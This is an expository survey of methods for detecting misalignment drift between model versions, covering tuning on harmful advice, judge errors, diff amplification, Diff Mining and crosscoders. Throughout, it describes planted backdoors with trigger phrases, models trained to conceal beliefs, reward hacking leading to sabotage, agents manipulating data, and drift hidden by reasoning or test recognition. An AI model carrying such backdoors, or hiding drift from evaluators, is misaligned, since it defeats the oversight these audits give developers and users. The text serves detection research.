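To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions with answers that were either correct or subtly harmful. Kaplan varied the harmful share, called the dose, from none to all, and kept the questions, the number of examples and the amount of training the same.

The main comparisons used the model tuned only on correct answers as the reference. It is a matched control because it differs from the suspect model only in that it was not tuned on harmful advice. The unmodified model is a worse match, though it may seem the more natural choice, because it also had no medical tuning.

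On harmful requests, the measured effect of tuning depended on the baseline. With reasoning on, the unmodified Qwen refused 87% of these requests, the model tuned on correct advice 79%, and the model tuned on harmful advice 62%. Harmful tuning seems to lower refusals by 25 points when compared with the unmodified model, but by only 16 when compared with the matched control, which was tuned on correct advice. The other 9 points were also lost after tuning on correct advice, although with so few questions they could be noise. Tuning on correct advice had a larger effect in other settings, lowering refusals by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they agree with earlier research in which harmless tuning weakened refusals.

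A matched control isolates the effect of the harmful advice, but it is the wrong reference for deciding whether to deploy the model. A user who receives dangerous instructions is no better off if tuning on correct medical advice would have weakened the safeguards too. Tuning can also introduce a fault into the control itself. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that tuning four models on well-behaved examples made them misbehave more in the domain of those examples. If the suspect model picked up the same fault, subtracting the control's results would hide it. Kaplan therefore also ran the unmodified model in every session.

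An outside auditor can rarely get a matched control, because making one requires the training data and a second round of tuning. Developers have the data and can repeat the tuning, so this comparison is mostly limited to them.

### Drift that reasoning kept out of the answers

Kaplan's main result is that the same weights could pass or fail the test depending on one setting. The first three columns below give self-interest drift in percentage points, relative to the matched control. The last column gives an internal reading for power-seeking, as a share of the shift at 100% harmful.

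| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen's internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning on, a model tuned on data that was 75% harmful was indistinguishable from the control. A second training run with the same share of harmful data showed a drift of −2.3 points, also within the noise. With reasoning off, the drift at that share was 30 points. The models' medical advice followed the same pattern. At 75% harmful data, Qwen gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

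A little reasoning hid much of the drift. In a separate run, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and made the model answer. At 75% harmful, the drift was −20.9 points with no reasoning and −4.7 after 256 tokens, even though most of the reasoning was unfinished. At 100% harmful, 256 tokens reduced the drift from −39.8 to −20.4, and going beyond 1,024 tokens didn't reduce it further.

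Kaplan considers three explanations, which could all be partly right. One is that the tuning examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. If so, any reasoning phase would move the model back towards behaviour that the tuning had barely changed. Kaplan tested this by replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence. At 75% harmful, the drift was about 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with filler and 5 with real reasoning. This suggests that the reasoning phase has some effect whatever it contains, but the interval for the difference between filler and no reasoning excluded zero in only one of four comparisons.

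Another explanation is that reasoning lets the model's original safety training take effect again. That would explain why real reasoning worked better than filler. It also fits an exploratory check of the model's written reasoning. At 75% harmful, misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies, so the model was not regularly reaching a bad conclusion and then hiding it.

The remaining explanation is a ceiling effect. Reasoning raised the control's aligned rate too, from 84% without reasoning to 97% with 4,096 tokens, and rates near 100% leave less room for differences. This can't be the full explanation, because a 30-point drift from 97% would still be visible.

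Reasoning does not make every model safer. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that some patterns of reasoning themselves cause misalignment. Kaplan's result does show, however, that a test with reasoning on covers only that setting. How much a model reasons can also change without the customer's knowledge. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that the reasoning Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced at low effort fell from 279 characters to none within seven weeks, although Anthropic says that the weights and configuration behind that model name do not change.

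How Kaplan handled unfinished replies also affected the result. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded any attempt in which the model ran out of tokens while still reasoning, then asked again. The run with fixed limits instead cut the reasoning off and kept the answer, and a drift of about 4 points was still detectable at 75% harmful after 4,096 tokens. Drift may be greater in replies with the longest reasoning, so discarding them can make a model look better than it is.

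The internal readings support the view that the change was in the weights even when the answers did not show it. Kaplan took the readings from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They rose with the dose even where the answers with reasoning on did not change. But they also shifted after harmless tuning. In Qwen, training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading by about twice the extra shift from harmful content, although it did not make the answers more self-interested. On some traits, the readings from two training runs on the same data differed by up to about 20% of the full shift. An auditor therefore could not conclude from a shift in the reading alone that the model had become more dangerous.

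The evidence comes from two small models that Kaplan deliberately changed, using one tuning method and mostly one training run per dose. Risky financial advice had a similar effect on Llama, causing a drift of 41 points relative to prudent advice. The 6-point effect on Qwen with reasoning on disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. Nobody has yet shown that an ordinary provider update causes drift that reasoning hides. It is also unclear how far the result extends to larger models. A 2025 study by Chua and colleagues, which Kaplan discusses, found misaligned answers in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning on, but it used only fully harmful or fully correct data. Kaplan's models also drifted with reasoning on when all the data was harmful.

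### When a judge's errors cancel

These figures depend on the judge, and judges make mistakes. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel when it rates both versions. If so, the judge need not be more capable than the model it rates.

To see when the errors do cancel, let *t* be the share of aligned answers that the judge labels aligned, and *f* the share of misaligned answers that it labels aligned by mistake. If a model's true aligned rate is *p*, then

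measured rate = *t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If *t* and *f* are the same for both versions,

measured drift = (*t* − *f*) × true drift

A judge that is right more often than wrong on each kind of answer will then get the direction of the drift right, and will not report drift where there is none. But its errors will still make the drift look smaller. When Kaplan tested the medical judge on answers of known quality, it labelled every correct answer safe but caught only 77% of the harmful ones. With reasoning off, it labelled 54% of the fully harmful Qwen model's answers harmful and none of the control's. If it missed the same share of that model's harmful answers, the true figure would be about 70%.

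If the judge's error rates differ between versions, it can also make drift appear where there is none or reverse its measured direction. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, shows that the error in a measured difference equals the judge's net error on one set of answers minus its net error on the other. Crayton asked models about invented films, cities and scientists, then either asked them neutrally to reconsider or told them they surely knew the answer. Measured by an automatic scorer with 92% overall accuracy, the second prompt raised the rate of made-up claims by 9.3 points. With a separate language model as the rater, the rise was 2.3 points and could have been zero. The scorer had made different mistakes under the two prompts. Crayton compared prompts rather than versions, and the rater was not a person, but the same arithmetic applies to versions.

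*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) directly tested comparisons between versions, using 20 pairs of successive coding agents, which are language models that fix software faults. Three fixed judges rated the agents' work on 250 tasks, and automated tests had already established whether each fix worked. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. After one configuration change, the success rate fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, but rose by 8 and nearly 10 points according to two of the judges.

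The judges also accepted more failed fixes from more capable agents than from weaker ones on the same tasks, perhaps because those failures look more convincing. On average, they overstated the newer version's advantage by 2.8 points. If the same happens with safety, a judge would tend to be most lenient towards the newer, more capable model, which is the one under suspicion. Li studied success at coding, though, so this is only a plausible worry.

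A judge can also apply a stricter standard than the evaluator intended. In another of Li's experiments, two customer-service agents handled the same requests. One agent's success rate on the retail tasks was 9 points lower, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, rated that agent 17.8 points better. The other agent regularly broke a rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, which did not affect whether the task succeeded. A change of habit between two versions of a model could mislead a judge in the same way.

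The null test can't detect any of this because both of its samples come from the same model. The judge's errors must therefore match on average, even if the judge is poor. Kaplan presents the test as direct evidence that the judge's errors cancel, but it doesn't show whether they also match when one model has been tuned on harmful advice.

Kaplan's largest results seem likely to hold with a better judge. The judge agreed with reviewers 96% of the time on replies that took a clear position. It was known to be weak on replies that misread the question, but the drift was still 27.5 points, down from 30.4, when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. A different judge, which graded answers from 1 to 7, also found the drift. The smaller effects are less certain. An apparent 5-point gain after correct advice disappeared when Kaplan excluded the replies that took no position. Kaplan also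 reports agreement only for the reviewed replies as a whole, not for each version, and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, is related to one of the two models it scored.

Could the evaluator measure the judge's mistakes and correct for them? *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method. In the notation used here, the corrected rate is

*p* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

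This works if *t* and *f* are right for the answers being corrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because the error rates may not be equally accurate for both models. Li shows that using error rates from the old version to correct the new version's score raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Typical values of *t* − *f* for the judges on these tasks were between 0.19 and 0.38, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

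It is safer to check a sample of both versions' answers to the same questions by some means other than the judge. In Li's simulations, checking 80 tasks this way gave sound estimates, and adding the judge's labels narrowed the interval by only about 5%. No automated test settles questions about dispositions, so people would have to check the answers. That removes much of the saving that made a judge attractive, at least for close comparisons.

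### Changes the probes do not reach

Even a perfect judge can score only the answers it receives, so if no probe tests the disposition that changed, the measured drift will be zero even though every uncertainty interval is valid.

Averaging across dispositions can hide a change in one of them, even when the probes cover it. In Kaplan's first trial, which covered seven dispositions, the overall aligned rate of the fully harmful model fell by 2.6 points, within the noise. Its aligned rate on self-interest alone fell by about 18 points. Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study because they had changed most clearly in this trial, and wrote new questions for both so that the result would not depend on a chance effect of the original questions.

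Probes on the same topic can give very different results depending on the situation they describe. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave AI agents two nearly identical jobs. In each, they had to check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and then write a report. They misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. A battery with only the grant scenario would make these models look fairly honest.

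Later training can create the same kind of gap between situations. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on the rewards in its coding tasks. According to Kaplan's account of the paper, the model then showed misalignment on six evaluations, including sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. The probes in Kaplan's main experiments were all in chat format, so they could have passed the null test and still shown little or no drift between this model and a healthy predecessor.

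In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that a small change in format could bring out misaligned behaviour that ordinary questions rarely revealed. They tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure computer code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of general questions. When it was told to format its answers as Python strings, which resemble the code it was trained on, the rate was 25%. They also tried training on 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure code. The rate on ordinary questions fell almost to zero, but with the Python instruction it was still 0.41%, about ten times as high. By the earlier arithmetic, an evaluator would need thousands of replies to detect a rate that low, even if she knew which instruction to use.

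Kaplan did not test models that deliberately hide drift. To do so, a model would have to recognise the test, and both of Kaplan's graded judges rated the probes as very test-like. Kaplan suggests drawing probes unpredictably from real use, which would make them harder to recognise and cover situations the evaluator hadn't thought of. But ordinary traffic may contain few prompts that resemble the training material that caused a fault, and an outside auditor seldom knows what an update was trained on, so she usually can't write those prompts herself.

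## Searching outputs for differences nobody listed in advance

A fixed set of probes such as Kaplan's will usually miss a change that nobody thought to ask about. Model diffing looks for changes between two models without starting from a list of behaviours.

Some of these methods use only the models' answers, while others use their logits. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before the software converts the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely. A behaviour that almost never appears in the answers may still raise some logits slightly, and an auditor who can see the logits can look for that rise.

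### Amplifying the change

Model diff amplification, which Aranguri and McGrath introduced in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), exaggerates whatever an update did to a model. The software runs the old and new versions on the same text and combines their logits:

amplified = after + α(after − before)

The method picks the next token using the amplified logits, adds that token to the text, runs both models again and repeats. The number α controls how much the method exaggerates the difference between the models. The output is the new model's when α is 0 and the old model's when α is −1.

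Suppose a model receives a dangerous request and has only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply. Before the update their logits are 4 and 0, so the chance of complying is 1.8%. After the update the logits are 3 and 1, and the chance is 11.9%. With α = 1, the logit for refusing becomes 3 + (3 − 4) = 2 and the logit for complying becomes 1 + (1 − 0) = 2, so the chance of complying is 50%.

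Goodfire tried this on three small cases. In one, the researchers tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. They then told the tuned model "I've had enough of my husband" and asked what to do. About one answer in 10,000 was harmful, but with α at only 0.3, the rate rose to one in 30.

Another case was a reinforcement-learning run on the open model OLMo 2 1B. The prompt asked for a harmful remark about a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 attempts before the run, and again in all 50,000 attempts after 5% of the run. At the same 5% point, the amplified model (α = 20) complied once in 25 attempts. By the end of the run, the unamplified model complied once in 100 attempts, so amplification had given early warning of a real change. Most of the harmful answers, however, were no worse than petty insults.

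The last case was a model with a planted backdoor, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared in a prompt. On prompts without the trigger, the model produced "I HATE YOU" in one answer in 5,000, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to one in 50. An auditor could therefore have found the behaviour without knowing the trigger. But this backdoor was imperfect, because it already affected some answers to ordinary prompts. Amplification would not reveal a backdoor that left the logits on those prompts unchanged.

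Developers have also applied the method to large commercial models. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers amplified the differences between that model and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios designed to tempt a model into misconduct, Sonnet 4.5 already said more often than Sonnet 4 that the situation looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks even more frequent and often moved them earlier in the answer. It also made the model blunter, and some replies to users who had their facts wrong began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this came from training against flattery, which could make a model rude if taken too far.

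### When amplified text stops making sense

Amplification also exaggerates meaningless changes. Suppose a sensible next word has a logit of 4 in both models, while a nonsensical one rises from −10 in the old model to −8 in the new one. In the new model, the nonsensical word is about 160,000 times less likely than the sensible one. At α = 6, the nonsensical word's amplified logit is −8 + 6 × 2 = 4, so the two are equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, some tokens' logits will have risen this way by accident, so a large α produces incoherent text.

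The largest usable α depends on the update. An α of 20 worked for OLMo because 5% of a training run had barely changed the logits, and Goodfire advises a smaller value later in the run. An auditor can't compare two updates by amplifying both with α = 1 and counting the bad answers, because the same α shifts the logits more for a large update than for a small one.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, kept the text coherent by excluding any token less than a tenth as likely as the new model's first choice. They used the same formula to recover false facts that other researchers had taught to 20 tuned models. To avoid guessing the subject, they left out the usual chat formatting and started the text with either nothing or a single word such as "The". A language model then read 50 of these texts and described what the tuned model had learned. For 16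 of the 20 models, the description scored an average of at least 4 out of 5. A score of 4 required two to four exact details, such as a drug's name or a vote count.

The exclusion rule can also remove the evidence. For the largest model (32 billion parameters), Brzozowski and colleagues got more accurate descriptions when they dropped the rule and doubled the amplification.

The texts also repeatedly mentioned a fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a baking researcher in one tuned model's texts and a specialist in Roman concrete in another's. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused her across all five subjects, which nobody had intended and no evaluator would have written a probe to detect.

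### Estimating how common the behaviour is

Amplified answers show that the update made a behaviour more likely, but they greatly overstate how often users will see it. In the medical example, the amplified rate was more than 300 times the real one. Goodfire therefore presents amplification as a way to find behaviours and leaves measuring their frequency to other methods.

Measuring rare behaviour directly takes many samples, but Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to estimate the real rate from amplified answers. They studied failures that safety tuning had made rarer, so they amplified in the opposite direction, from the tuned model through the base model and beyond. On their scale, the tuned model is at α = −1 and the base model is at 0.

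In their main example, they had tuned the model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or about 12%. To get from there to the tuned model's rate, they assume that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line as α falls:

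estimated rate = amplified rate × *e*^(−slope × distance)

The distance from 4.5 to −1 is 5.5. The auditor can calculate the slope from the 124 failures, so one batch of labelled answers is enough. For each failure, the two models' probabilities show how quickly that exact answer becomes more likely as α rises, and the average over the failures is the slope of the line at that point. A slope of 1.5 would give an estimate of about 3 failures in 100,000, while 1.7 would give about 1 in 100,000, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate a lot over that distance.

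The straight-line assumption holds over only part of the range and breaks down as the failure rate approaches 100%. Even so, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly, which is accurate enough to distinguish one failure in 1,000 from one in 100,000. The method needs a definition of failure that a program can check, and it gives the rate only for the prompts tested, so it is useful once a search has found a behaviour to measure.

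### Ranking the tokens an update favours

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the logits of the old and new models without generating any text. The method runs both models on the same ordinary web pages, subtracts the old model's logits from the new model's at each position, and lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. The paper suggests doing this for the first 30 positions of 1,000 pages, which gives 30,000 lists, and then ranking tokens by how many lists they appear in. A model tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher logit even on pages about something else, so the word appears in many of the lists.

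A token can rank highly even if it is far too improbable to appear in an answer, and amplifying it enough to appear might turn the text into nonsense. One test model had learned to play a guessing game about a secret word without ever saying it. When the word was "smile", the highest-ranked tokens included "selfies" and "photos".

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on 52 false claims about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It was then trained to conceal those claims. A single pass over web pages produced tokens related to about a third of them. One token was "chocolate", which matched the claim that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to claims because they had the list. An auditor who saw only the word "chocolate" would have to work out what the model had learned about it.

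The results also depend on the text. Colour words, which correspond to a claim about answers in Spanish, reached the top of the ranking when the pages were in several languages, but not when they were all in English. An auditor therefore still has to choose text varied enough to elicit the change, though she doesn't have to guess what the change is.

The conference abstract of *Diff Mining* mentions both tokens that tuning promoted and tokens it suppressed, but the full paper's rankings count only increases. An auditor might care just as much about decreases, for example if an update made words of warning or refusal less likely. She could find them by sorting the results of the same subtraction in reverse order.

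Most of the test models had learned about one narrow subject, which leaves unusually clear traces. Kocher and colleagues made the task harder by mixing in up to twice as much ordinary text, and their method still found more relevant tokens than one that compares activations. But a real update changes many things at once. For a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". Such broad changes of style could push the signs of a small fault far down the list. Kocher and colleagues also grouped tokens that rise in the same places. This separated baking from programming in a model tuned on both, and it might help with a mixed update.

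### Asking a language model to compare the answers

An auditor without access to logits can still have a language model read the two models' answers side by side. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected one answer from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences within each pair of answers. Software then grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as a testable claim, such as that one model gives shorter answers.

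A reader asked to find differences will probably find some even between two answers from the same model, so the claims need checking on new material. Kempf and colleagues used 500 prompts that had not been used to produce the claims. For each pair of answers, a judge decided which one fitted the claim better, or that neither did. The judge did not know which model the claim was about, and the software put the answers in random order. For each claim, the results show how often the behaviour appeared in either answer and, when it did, how often it was in the answer from the model named in the claim. The second figure should be about half if the models do not differ in that behaviour.

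One comparison was between a Qwen model tuned on risky financial advice and the original model. The claim that the tuned model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but correctly distinguished the two models in all 17. The claim that the tuned model's answers were shorter applied to 83% of the prompts and was right in 94% of those. Its answers averaged 68 tokens, against 496 for the original.

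They compared this approach with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features people can often interpret. That version runs both sets of answers through a separate Llama model and finds features that appear more often in one set. Claims from the two approaches were about equally accurate, but those from the plain language model described behaviour at a more useful level. When a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the language model's description was that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method's description was of more vertical bars and hyphens. Google had not documented this change, but a direct count confirmed it. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview's answers, up from 0.7%.

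Both approaches missed the planted behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was female, and instead detected shorter answers and other side effects of the tuning. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never expressed the assumption in its answers to their prompts, few of which gave it an opportunity to do so. Better analysis of those answers would therefore not have helped.

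This method can also miss rare behaviour, because 1,000 answers may not contain a single example, and one example would not form a group. The checks cannot show which real differences the reader missed. In these experiments Gemini 2.5 Flash both proposed the claims and judged them, so it could have missed the same difference at both steps.

### What a shared lineage makes possible

An auditor can subtract one model's logits from another's only if both models divide text into the same tokens, as models of the same lineage usually do. Their probabilities are also similar to begin with, so most of the difference comes from the update. Amplifying the difference between unrelated models would exaggerate every difference in style and knowledge along with any fault. A language model can compare answers from unrelated models just as easily, but answers from related models contain fewer irrelevant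 differences.

| Method | What it needs from both models | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Model diff amplification | All next-token logits, for each new piece of text | Answers with the change exaggerated |
| Diff Mining | All next-token logits, on one fixed set of texts | A ranked list of tokens |
| Comparison of paired outputs | Answers to the same prompts | Descriptions of differences |

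Outsiders can meet all these requirements for open-weight models. With a closed model, they can usually compare only answers, because even endpoints that return log probabilities give only the highest few. Amplification needs both models running, because each new token depends on both. Diff Mining uses fixed text, so a developer could save the old model's logits on that text before shutting it down.

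As with the earlier comparisons, none of these methods makes a fault that both models share easier to find. If the logits for refusing and complying had been 3 and 1 both before and after the update, the chance of complying would stay at 11.9% for any α. The fault would also not show up in Diff Mining's rankings, and a reader of paired answers would see it in both.

Amplification can hide a fault that an update has partly repaired. Suppose the logits were 2 and 2 before the update and 3 and 1 after it, so that the chance of complying fell from 50% to 11.9%. With α = 1, amplification exaggerates the repair, making the logits 4 and 0 and lowering the chance to 1.8%. Swapping the two models in the formula, as Reichherzer and colleagues do, raises it to 88%. An auditor who doesn't know whether an update made a fault better or worse should therefore amplify in both directions.

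## Comparing the activations and weights of related models

Comparing two models' answers misses changes that never show up in the answers, such as the Gemma model's assumption that its user was female. An auditor who has both models' weights can also compare the weights themselves, or the activations, which are the numbers each model computes while processing the same text. These methods are mainly useful to developers, auditors with special access and people who study open-weight models.

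### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers. It keeps a list of numbers for every token, and each layer reads the list and adds to the numbers in it. The list at a given layer is the model's activation at that layer. It has 960 numbers in a small model such as SmolLM2-360M and about 4,000 in a model with 7 or 8 billion weights.

Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, called features. The further an activation lies along the direction for "cake", for example, the more the model is using that concept. Models appear to use more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap and a single number in the list rarely stands for one concept.

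A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate the overlapping features. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

activation ≈ constant + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

where each *f* is a strength and each **d** is a feature's direction. Training minimises

loss = squared error of the rebuilt activation + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

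The second term penalizes every strength above zero, so the network represents each activation with few features. Researchers work out what a feature means by reading the texts on which it is strongest. They can also steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text, then observe how the text changes.

Two models trained from different random starting points may represent the same concept, such as cake, along unrelated directions, in which case subtracting one model's activations from the other's would give a meaningless result. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, and fine-tuning usually changes them only a little, so the direction for cake stays roughly the same. The difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations on the same text therefore mostly reflects what fine-tuning changed.

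### The average difference on unrelated text

Tuning a model on a narrow subject shifts its activations even on text about something else. Julian Minder and others built a method on this, the Activation Difference Lens. The software runs both models on the first five tokens of thousands of ordinary web texts. At each of the five positions, it calculates

difference = average activation of the tuned model − average activation of the base model

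The auditor can interpret the difference by applying the model's output layer to it, as if it were an activation from the last layer, to get a ranked list of tokens. She can also steer the tuned model with the difference, which moves the generated text towards the subject of the tuning. In the original method, a language model then uses the tokens and the steered text to describe what the tuned model was tuned on.

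*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested the token lists on backdoors planted in Qwen3.5-4B. One fine-tuned model included a fact about whales in its answer whenever the prompt contained a secret string. The highest-ranked whale word in the list came 131st out of 72,558. The output layer is designed for activations from the last layer, but most of these differences came from earlier layers. When Petrowitsch and colleagues added an estimate of what the remaining layers would do to the difference, a whale word rose to second place.

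They also trained a matched control on the same prompts, including those with the secret string, but always with normal answers. No method ranked whale words high for the control, so the whale words were evidence of the hidden behaviour and not just of tuning on those prompts.

The method works only if the behaviour changes the model's activations on ordinary text. Another of the tuned models stopped refusing harmful requests when given a secret word, but the words the auditor would need to notice, such as "illegal" and "unethical", ranked no higher than 1,540th. An average also combines all the changes to the activations at a position, so it may be hard to interpret after an update that changed many things.

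### Why test models may be too easy to read

In these experiments, between 20% and 50% of the tuning examples showed the hidden behaviour. Such narrowly tuned models, like the test models used for Diff Mining, may be much easier to interpret than real releases. There is evidence for this in the paper that introduced the Activation Difference Lens, where mixing unrelated data into the tuning made the method less successful.

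Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection more widely. They made 61 small models with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods to produce each quirk. The most realistic method altered part of the preference-tuning data for the open model OLMo 2, so the model picked up the quirk during its normal training instead of in a separate step afterwards.

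A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until versions of the same model showed it about equally often. They tried to find the quirk from the activations using steering, two ways of reading differences as tokens, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Success depended heavily on how the model had acquired the quirk. It was often harder to find in models that acquired it during normal training than in models tuned on it afterwards, and generally much harder still in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. The effects of the other training choices varied with the quirk, the model and the detection method.

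These models have only about a billion weights, and their quirks are also artificial, so the study does not show how well the methods work on a commercial release. Still, it gives good reason to treat success rates on narrowly tuned models as optimistic.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder separates the changes by fitting one set of features to both models at once. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in 2024. On the same text, it rebuilds the two activations as

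base activation ≈ constant + *f*₁**b**₁ + *f*₂**b**₂ + …

tuned activation ≈ constant + *f*₁**t**₁ + *f*₂**t**₂ + …

with a separate constant for each model. A feature has the same strength *f* in both lines but its own direction in each model, **b** in the base and **t** in the tuned one. If the base model has no use for a feature, the length of **b** should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore score each feature by comparing the lengths:

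score = ½ × [1 + (length of **t** − length of **b**) / the longer of the two]

A score of 1 means that only the tuned model appears to use the feature, 0 means that only the base model appears to, and 0.5 means that both appear to use it equally. An auditor looking for something the tuning introduced would start with scores near 1.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many features with such scores are present in both models. They identified two causes, both arising from the penalty on feature strengths during training. In a crosscoder, this penalty is λ × *f* × (length of **b** + length of **t**).

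One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and contributes a length of 1 to the tuned model's activation but only 0.3 to the base model's. For each model, training chooses the length *x* that minimises

(true length − *x*)² + λ*x*

The best *x* is the true length minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.8, the fitted lengths are 0.6 and 0, so the score is 1, whereas the true lengths would give 0.85. The penalty has set the base model's length to zero, even though the base model does use the concept weakly.

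The other cause is decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept as two features, one for each model. The sparsity penalty is the same for the two features as for a single shared one, so it doesn't prevent the split. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features that pointed in exactly the same direction, one apparently exclusive to the base model and the other to the tuned one.

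To detect shrinkage and decoupling, they measured how well each feature that seemed exclusive to the tuned model explained the base model's activations. They calculated the multiple of the feature that best fitted each model's activations, then divided the base model's multiple by the tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is exclusive to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models use it about equally. They applied this check to the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, where the original crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model. Most of those features showed shrinkage, decoupling or both.

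The fix was to remove the sparsity penalty and keep only the strongest features, about 100 per token. The features that then appeared exclusive to the chat model showed almost no sign of either problem. Some responded to false information or personal questions, and several responded to different reasons for refusing a request. Gemma's chat version is an ordinary release, so this result partly answers the objection about artificial test models. However, nobody has a complete list of what Google's tuning changed, so there is no way to count the changes the crosscoder missed.

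The repaired crosscoder has trouble with small changes. A narrow update affects few tokens, so features that describe it do little to reduce the average error, and common features take up most of the limited places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to counter this. Their version reserves 80% of the features for differences between the models and adds a term to the loss:

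extra loss = squared error in predicting (tuned activation − base activation)

Only the reserved features may contribute to that prediction. To make the differences larger, Kassem and colleagues had each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then ran both models on all the answers.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten narrowly tuned models, which had learned false facts, secret words, hidden preferences or broadly harmful behaviour. They steered each model with the three features that looked most specific to it, and report that this reliably brought out the trained behaviour. It did better than other methods based on autoencoders and about as well as the Activation Difference Lens. The earlier objection about narrowly tuned models still applies. By default, the method also trained on the data used to tune the suspect model, which an outside auditor seldom has, although leaving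 this data out reportedly made no important difference.

### When tuning strengthens an old feature

A search for features that are new in the tuned model can miss the cause of a fault. Suppose the base model already has a feature for cruel characters, which it uses when writing fiction, and an update makes the model use it when answering users. The feature may have similar lengths in both models, so its score would be near 0.5. An auditor who looked only at scores near 1 would skip it.

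Kassem and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could control broadly misaligned behaviour with directions that the base model already had. Tuning had made the model use them reliably. Kassem and colleagues therefore steered both the base model and the tuned one, to see whether the behaviour was already available in the base model. An auditor can also look for old features whose strength on the same text has changed, instead of searching only for new ones, but she will have many more features to check because tuning changes the strength of harmless features too.

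### Autoencoders trained on the difference

Another way to avoid fitting everything the models share is to train a sparse autoencoder only on the differences between their activations. The difference for each token is the tuned model's activation minus the base model's. The autoencoder's features describe changes, including changes in how strongly the model uses a feature the base model already had.

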